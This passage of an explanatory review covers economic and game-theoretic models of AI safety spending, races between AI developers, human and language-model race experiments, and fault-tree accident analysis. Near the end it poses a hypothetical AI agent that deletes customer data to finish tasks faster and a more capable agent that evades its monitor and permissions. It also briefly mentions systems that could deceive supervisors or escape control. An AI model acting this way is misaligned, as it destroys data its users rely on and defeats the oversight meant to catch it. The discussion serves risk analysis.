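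ζ is plausibly above 1 for AI. If companies release systems twice as fast, evaluators have half as long to test each one, and developers may build the next system before they understand what went wrong with the last. Amodei's case for pacing relies on a similar argument. But some precautions cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against accidents at 10 laboratories about as well as at one. They note that other precautions, such as safety equipment, are needed at each laboratory.

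Shared precautions can make faster progress safer even if ζ is somewhat above 1, because the planner has more reason to spend on them when progress is faster. In the 2024 model, the limit on ζ rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), but only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety. In the simulation that doesn't happen until about 2049, so the stricter limit of 1 would apply today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the lack of any safety effort before the peak is unappealing, and they say a small change to the hazard function would fix it.

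They also give two caveats that advocates of speed sometimes leave out. Their result is not an argument against regulation, because growth reduces risk partly by leading to strict regulation sooner. The result also assumes that policy is optimal, which is doubtful in an industry where companies are racing one another.

### Speed and direction

Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional and study its speed. The planner in their model can give up consumption for safety but can't move researchers from capability to safety, because all technology advances together. A society could follow their advice to grow faster and also put a larger share of its research into safety. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model included a choice between two kinds of research, so it is closer to the dispute about AI in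 this respect.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the limitation. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. In this example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years, so safety improves with time alone, regardless of how fast technology advances.

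Suppose the hazard in this example starts at 5 percent a year. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), H adds up to 0.1 over all future time, and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Safety improves at the same rate in both cases, but in the second that rate is too slow relative to technology's growth to keep H finite.

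This is the claim about capability and safety in mathematical form, and it holds as long as safety progress doesn't speed up when capability does. For AI, that assumption is probably too strong, because better models help safety researchers too. But safety also depends on things that take calendar time, such as gaining experience with a system in use or passing a law. Whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk depends heavily on how much safety knowledge comes with capability and how much needs separate time or effort.

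The models also disagree about when to do safety research. In Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models, safety's share rises over time as people get richer. Gan models a single AI company during 18 months of very rapid progress and finds that it should give safety more compute, relative to customers, early in the period than later. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining hazard, and the danger in the model ends when the rapid progress does. Gan also assumes that services to customers are equally valuable at every date and that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not its amount. If the dangerous period for AI lasts only a few years, delaying safety research until people are richer would be a poor plan.

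### How much safety spending is worthwhile

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth

$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 per person

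This $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP.

The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth. To work out how much to spend in practice, Jones also had to assume how much risk the money removes. In his baseline, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, realised after 10 years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Each further year's GDP would remove half of the remaining removable risk.

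On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for 10 years. Jones then varied one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending (share of GDP per year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
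| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend on safety falls when spending does little, because people would get too little safety for their money. It also falls, though less, when spending is very effective, because less money is needed.

If spending is weak enough, the best amount is zero. This happens roughly when

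ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the risk is realised, and W is what removing the removable risk is worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. The drop is steep. When a year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk, the best spending is 7.2 percent of GDP a year, but when it removes 10 percent, the best spending is nothing at all. Spending also isn't worthwhile at the baseline effectiveness if the initial risk is only 0.1 percent.

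To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn uniformly at random: 0 to 2 percent for the initial risk, 0 to 100 percent for the removable share, and 0 to 0.99 for ξ. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. He therefore concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even for people who care only about those alive today.

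One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 200 times the rough estimate of $1.2 billion for Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute. Jones's conclusion could therefore be far too high and still support much more spending than there is now. But the 65 percent depends on the ranges he chose, and he had no data on how much extinction risk a dollar of safety work removes. He also assumed that the first dollars do the most good. In a field with few experienced researchers, a sudden increase in funding might do little until more people had been trained.

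Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk, so his calculation can't be used to test whether less safety effort leads to more accidents. It also doesn't give the right share of research to devote to safety, because spending in his model is anything that costs money and reduces danger, which could include slower deployment or better preparation for failures.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which considers a broader set of scenarios for advanced AI. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety and alignment research, and they judge current efforts insufficient.

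### How much risk is worth taking

Jones's 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, considered how much risk people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

The γ = 2 case in the earlier table shows why longer life matters so much. On the scale behind that table, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/c, or 0.75 when consumption is 4. If AI quadruples a person's consumption to 16, a year is worth about 0.94, so she should accept a risk of at most 20 percent. Even unlimited wealth would raise a year's value only to 1 and the acceptable risk to 25 percent.

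Suppose AI also extends her remaining life from 40 years to 80. Without AI, her future is worth 40 × 0.75 = 30. With it, her future is worth 80 × 0.9375 = 75 if she survives, so she should accept a risk of up to 60 percent. Extra consumption soon adds little value for her, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the last. These figures ignore discounting and future generations, and anyone who gives weight to the people who would never be born should accept much less risk.

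Safety research is valuable even to someone willing to take a large risk. In the last example, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.75 to her, the same as an extra year of life at her present standard of living. Spending on safety becomes more worthwhile as the potential gains from AI grow, because people have to survive to enjoy them.

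## Competition between developers, in game models and in experiments with people

In the growth models, a planner weighs the danger to everyone, but AI companies decide separately how fast to go. A company that fears an accident may still take risks that it wishes its rivals wouldn't take.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of three companies $100 billion. One of them could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing its next model early, mostly by taking customers from the other two, but this would raise the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected cost to that company is $1 billion, which is less than it would earn, so it releases early, although the expected cost to the three combined is $3 billion. If all three do the same, the probability rises by three points and the expected cost to each is $3 billion. Each also earns little of the extra $2 billion, because few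 customers switch when all three speed up equally.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a company's speed creates for others. In the example, it is two-thirds of the danger to the companies, and it would be larger if we counted the public. The companies also race because being ahead wins customers, even though they can't all be ahead.

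In some game models of competition between AI companies, the companies trade safety against speed. These models are directly relevant to whether too little safety effort leads to accidents. In other models, the companies choose only how fast to advance.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In a two-team example, each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

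Suppose team A is ahead of team B in skill by 0.3. If there is a disaster, both teams get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5. Both teams would therefore rather lose than have a disaster.

If both choose full safety, A wins and gets 1, while B gets 0.5. But B could win and get almost 0.7 by lowering its safety to just under 0.7. A would respond by lowering its own safety a little, and B would undercut it again. This stops when A's safety reaches 0.6, because B would then have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would give B less than 0.3, whereas letting A win gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

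A still wins, but the probability of disaster is now 40 percent. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.6 and B's from 0.5 to 0.3. Both would prefer an agreement on full safety, but B would have a reason to break it.

More generally, write Δ for the leader's advantage in skill and e for enmity, the fraction of the prize that a team loses if its rival wins safely. B gains by undercutting A as long as

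s − Δ > (1 − e) · s

where s is A's safety level. This holds when s is above Δ/e, so A can't keep its safety above that level. The probability of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is larger than e.

| A's lead in skill | Disaster risk if e = 0.5 | Disaster risk if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

The danger is greatest when the teams are close in skill and each hates to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* reports that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Extra teams matter because they narrow the best team's average lead over the second best. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, that lead is 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. If everyone also knows everyone's skill and enmity is set to 1, the average risk of disaster rises from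 67 to 75 to 83 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another. In the same example with two teams, the risk is 50 percent if neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, and 67 percent if both teams know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell how much safety it has to give up to win, so it gives up less. This weakens the case for transparency, although the result comes from a race in which each team chooses its safety level only once.

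The example also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the winner takes the whole prize. But if customers refuse to buy unreliable products, some precautions help a company win. The model therefore better describes precautions that customers don't notice, such as research on whether a future system might escape control.

### More firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger part of the pool into speed, and there is a higher risk of doom if someone builds AGI.

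A calculation much simpler than their model gives the same direction. Suppose that n firms have equal resources and that each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. AGI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its resources that the winner spent on safety, and a firm gets nothing unless it wins safely. Each firm's best choice is then to spend a fraction

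(n − 1) / (2n − 1)

of its resources on speed. This is zero for a single firm, which has nobody to beat, 33 percent for two firms, 40 percent for three and 44 percent for five. The step from one firm to two matters far more than any later step, so a merger that reduces five firms to four would achieve little here.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational because a firm that drops out remains exposed to whatever its rivals build.

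Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom in some industries and lowers it in others, depending on whether they are above or below the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can help in some of the cases studied.

### When companies can pace themselves

In the two models above, teams race to a finish. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety, which could mean progress in alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, advances at a fixed rate g. A firm that races advances its capability at rate 1, which is faster than g. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both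 firms' profits.

Each firm's profit rises with its own capability, at rate α per unit, and falls with its rival's, at rate β. A firm that raced forever would face a hazard that changes over time. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing forever worth the same to the firm. The size of the effective hazard determines which of three kinds of equilibrium are possible. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each firm, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.

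| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower limit comes from comparing two firms that both race with two firms that both keep pace with safety. In the example, racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the effective hazard is less than that, a firm prefers to race even if its rival does the same, and permanent pacing breaks down. The upper limit concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If that firm slows to the speed of safety, it gives up profit growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1. When the hazard is above 1, the firm still gains by slowing down for a while, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

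In between, what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts with a small lead. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if the leader believes that its rival will never slow down, it does better to race at once, and the race continues. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 it would get by keeping level with safety until the rival catches up and then racing.

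In the model, moderate danger can therefore be worse than extreme danger, because extreme danger gives firms a selfish reason to slow down. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger too small to slow them down could still be far too large for the public.

A large gap between capability and safety can also remove firms' incentive to close it. Beyond a certain gap, two equally capable firms that would have paced at a smaller one race instead, because they would lose too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to danger in the meantime.

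Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping level with safety, but it also makes racing less dangerous. If the hazard is proportional to the gap, the growth given up and the danger of racing shrink together as g approaches 1, and the racing equilibrium can persist however fast safety advances. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, as in the paper's examples, it persists whenever each unit of the gap adds less than 4 to the hazard.

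If safety advances 99 percent as fast as a racing firm's capability, the gap between them widens very slowly, and so the danger grows very slowly. The result depends on the hazard starting from zero. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety, fast enough safety progress does rule out universal racing.

Armstrong and colleagues find that transparency can intensify a one-time race, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it can help sustain restraint when companies can respond to what they see, which is closer to how AI companies compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. If that delay is a year and safety advances at half the racing speed, the firm can gain the equivalent of half a year of racing. For a middle range of hazards, pacing then holds only if the delay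 is short enough. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten it.

Safety advances by itself in this model, so the model can't show what happens when companies cut their safety research. It does show that, with the same rate of safety research, rivals may either race or move at a safe pace, depending on what they expect.

### Racing companies and a common rule

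Gan built a numerical model of a race between three companies. It covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard rises with capability and the speed of advance, and falls with safety knowledge. Each company devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety, chooses what share goes to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

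A company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. Gan compared the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff.

| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
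| Three companies, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The difference arises because a racing company will accept a month of delay only for a much larger reduction in hazard. Under the common rule, an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The hazard externality adds 0.005 to the requirement, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075.

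The first row of the table shows Gan's assumptions rather than a finding. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. He then used the model to estimate how much difference a common rule would make if those numbers were right. When he started from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduced it to 3.8 percent. With a starting probability below about 12 percent, no strength of contest could reproduce the race he had assumed.

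The common rule is also extreme, because it would nearly halt research, with a research share of 0.06 percent for most of a period of nearly six years. If the companies could agree to a delay of only a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

Gan then raised the safety share at all three companies from 5 to 25 percent. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 percent, although the companies responded by raising capability research from 50 percent of compute to 75 percent, all that remained. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability was 4.1 percent.

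These results support the claim that more safety research lowers the risk, even among companies that are racing. They also suggest that slowing the race could lower it far more. However, the comparison between 53.6 and 4.1 percent is between a fairly modest change in budgets and a near-halt in capability research. The 12-month delay is a fairer comparison, and it reduces the probability to 47 percent with only 5 percent of compute going to safety. A large increase in the safety share therefore lowers the probability almost as much as a year's delay does.

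If one company alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves, which is a reason for caution about how much the pauses announced by individual companies can do.

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of development. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort or making it more effective. In Gan's model, risk falls when a larger share of effort goes to safety.

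In the model, the race would also end if every company published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each company's research would affect the danger from all of them equally, so they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late, omit some research and reach foreign rivals. Publishing could also make misuse easier, a danger the model does not include.

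### When companies spend safety gains on speed

In Gan's model, companies sped up when a larger share of their effort went to safety, an effect called risk compensation. Researchers have measured this effect among drivers but not among AI companies, so the evidence here comes from models.

How much of a safety gain is lost can depend on the kind of gain. In the two-team race with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the winner had a safety level of 0.6. Suppose that researchers publish a method that gives both teams 0.2 of safety without slowing them down. B's incentive to undercut depends only on A's total safety, so the teams again cut precautions until A's total is 0.6. A now gets only 0.4 from precautions that slow it down, so it finishes faster, but the probability of disaster is still 40 percent.

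Now suppose that the new method reduces the slowdown from each precaution by a quarter. To win, B must give up more safety for the same gain in speed, so the cutting stops when A's safety is 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls to 20 percent. In this example, reducing the slowdown from precautions helps, whereas a modest safety improvement that causes no slowdown is entirely lost. Such an improvement would also help if it were larger than 0.3, because B would run out of precautions to drop.

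In Gan's model, risk compensation weakens the case for safety research but doesn't overturn it. He made safety research 25 percent more productive, which would have cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies had kept their original speed. They raised their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability fell only to 66 percent. With larger gains in productivity, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

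Cheaper inputs can have a similar effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance and safety are

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the computing power spent on each, and A and B measure how productive it is. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance respond to more computing power, and θ shows how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. The safety level s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance.

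Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and computing power becomes so cheap that a company buys four times as much for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, s rises by 41 percent, and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster becomes about 93 percent. If θ is 1.5, s falls by 29 percent and the chance drops to about 86 percent, even though the company uses four times as much computing power for safety and the share going to safety hasn't changed.

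Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical companies, cheaper computing power lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. They solved the model numerically for many values but did not prove the result in general. The values of α, β and θ are unknown for advanced AI. Some training methods have made models both more helpful and less harmful, which would suggest a low θ, but this is weak evidence about systems that could deceive their supervisors.

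A subsidy to the more careful company can also backfire. It gives that company more to spend on safety, but it can lead a less careful rival to cut its own precautions to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found that a moderate subsidy to a somewhat more careful company often reduces overall safety. A very large subsidy to one company makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can put safety first. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A company that also gained from reaching advanced AI sooner might spend some of the subsidy on speed.

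### An experiment with people

Experiments can test whether people behave like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race online in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology, and in every round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time.

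Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a 100-point prize, which the players split if they tied.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

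The rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk was 10 percent, a player earned more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. At 60 and 90 percent, two players who chose Safe earned much more than two who chose Unsafe, but a player who kept choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival earned almost nothing.

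Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe almost equally often at 60 and 90 percent. In the analysis of choices after the first round, neither of these groups differed significantly from the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later.

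They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the fullest analyses, players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

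The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The relationship also changed with the player's own last choice. After choosing Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, players were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

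The game's rules may also explain some of the effect. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and Unsafe paid more in every round. People who fell behind and expected to lose could therefore have chosen Unsafe simply because it had the higher expected payoff. Unlike a losing player, a real company that is behind can still cause an accident and suffer for it.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns are exploratory. They hadn't predicted the patterns, and because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, the analysis can't show that one player's choice caused the other's. A new experiment would have to confirm the patterns, but they fit the middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm's best speed depends on what it expects its rival to do.

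Fernández Domingos and Han also compared the results with a simulation in which players copy strategies that earn more. With strong copying, the simulation predicted almost constant Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 percent and hardly any at 90 percent, which was far from what people did. The simulation fitted better after the researchers made copying weak and random changes of strategy more frequent. Because the better fit depended on these changes, it is only modest support for their explanation.

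### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the rates for seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

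A model whose average was close to the human one didn't necessarily play like a person. People differed widely from one another, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of strategies. The opponent's last choice best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the distance between the players.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. When they gave it a card with the current round's payoffs and risks already calculated, it chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent, even though the rules hadn't changed. A language model's choice in this game may therefore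 reflect poor arithmetic or the wording of the instructions more than any attitude to risk.

In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. But when the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). Results like these could matter if companies let AI agents make decisions about development, but they are poor evidence about how human executives respond to competition.

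### From the game to a laboratory

Players in the experiment put only their own earnings at risk, whereas a company that takes a risk with advanced AI may also harm its rivals and the public. The experiment therefore leaves out this hazard externality, one of the two reasons for racing in Gan's model. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they would bear the whole loss themselves. If they cared mostly about their own earnings, they might have been even less careful if others had shared the loss. But the stakes were small, and an executive who might destroy a company, or cause much wider harm, could be far more cautious than someone playing for points.

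The experiment doesn't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices either. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk varied. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, since it paid more in every round.

The players also did no research. They chose between two options with fixed consequences, and nothing they did in one round could make Unsafe development less dangerous in the next. In a company, safety research done this year can make next year's systems less dangerous, and rivals may benefit too if the company publishes it. This gives companies a reason to leave the research to others, which the game can't capture. A company that invests early enough can also be both fast and fairly safe.

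The experiment therefore resembles a decision about whether to skip a test before a release more than a decision about how much safety research to fund. It offers tentative evidence that people match a rival's risky choices when deciding whether to skip a test. Only the models address funding for safety research, and their results depend on how strongly the market rewards being first, which nobody has measured for AI. An experiment that let players invest in shared safety knowledge, made an accident harm every player, and varied the number of rivals would test more directly whether competition reduces safety research.

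## Accident models from safety engineering and the record of older technologies

The models of competition treat a company's safety as a single number. Engineers who work on reactors or airliners estimate that number from what can fail, how often, and what would stop the failure from spreading. Their industries also have decades of accident records, which advanced AI lacks.

### Estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened

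In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was. It couldn't get the answer from the operating record, because even by 1975 American reactors of the usual type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none had melted its fuel.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes an earlier, failed attempt to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. In the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first major accident. The commission blamed the error on the difficulty of estimating failures that share a cause.

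Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, agreed to lead a new study of reactor safety. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited him, worried about starting before anyone knew how to do such a study, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, and it used two kinds of diagram.

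An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what could happen next. At each safety system, the tree splits into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each taking account of what has already happened. Engineers estimate those probabilities with fault trees, which start from a failed safety system and work back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. They have data on pumps and valves even when the whole system has never failed.

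Rasmussen's team traced thousands of paths in this way and added up the probabilities of those that ended in a melted core. The total was about one chance in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the team expected by 1980.

### Three barriers

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its customer records, and about ten times a year the agent meets a task that it could finish fastest by deleting data it should keep. The agent's training should make it avoid the shortcut. If the training fails, a monitoring program should block the command, and if that fails too, limits on the agent's permissions should prevent the deletion.

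A fault tree for the monitor might have three branches: the command never reaches it (3 percent), it misjudges the command (5 percent), or staff wrongly override it (2 percent). Any one of these makes the monitor fail, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about one in ten. If a wrong override requires mistakes by two people, each with a 14 percent chance of making one, multiplying the two chances gives about 2 percent.

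If each of the three barriers fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the barriers are needed ten times a year, the probability of an accident in a given year is about 1 percent.

Now suppose the company installs a more capable agent. It issues commands that the monitor has never seen and gets around its permissions, so each barrier fails three times in ten. The probability that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Tripling each barrier's chance of failure has made an accident 27 times as likely on each occasion.

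Independence is a strong assumption. A faulty update might label live customer records as test data. The agent would then see no harm in deleting them, the monitor would let the command through and the permissions would allow it. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC, the simplest method for such cases assumes that a shared cause makes every component in a group fail at once. Suppose each of the three barriers fails one time in ten, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause. The probability that all three fail together is then 0.01 from the shared cause and 0.09³, or about 0.0007, from separate causes.

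| | Each barrier fails | All three fail | Chance of an accident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 1% |
| More capable agent, independent barriers | 3 in 10 | 0.027 | 24% |
| Shared cause | 1 in 10 | 0.011 | 10% |
| More capable agent, shared cause | 3 in 10 | 0.049 | 39% |

A fairly rare shared cause of failure makes the original system about 11 times as dangerous. In its reviews of shortcomings at nuclear plants, the NRC has found that the potential for failures with a shared cause is often a substantial part of the risk. The Fukushima plant had emergency power after the 2011 earthquake, but one tsunami then knocked out that power and other vital systems, and three reactors melted down.

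Safety research can reduce the hazard in this tree by making the agent less likely to take shortcuts, strengthening a barrier, adding a new one or removing a shared cause. In the third row of the table, halving each barrier's separate failures lowers the hazard by only about 6 percent, because most of the hazard comes from the shared cause. Halving the shared cause lowers it by almost half. A fourth barrier that relies on the same mislabelled records adds almost nothing, while an independent one that fails one time in ten, such as a separate system that holds back all large deletions, lowers the hazard by 90 percent. The same research budget could therefore have a very small or very large effect, which is another reason why the safety share alone is a poor guide to accidents.

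### What happened to the 1975 estimate

The NRC asked seven experts to review the Reactor Safety Study, and they reported in 1978. According to Bartel, they praised the method but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. It had also examined only two reactors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had compared the danger to the public with that of falling meteorites.

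Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failed, the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance error, and a relief valve stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped for hours, and the operators shut off pumps they needed.

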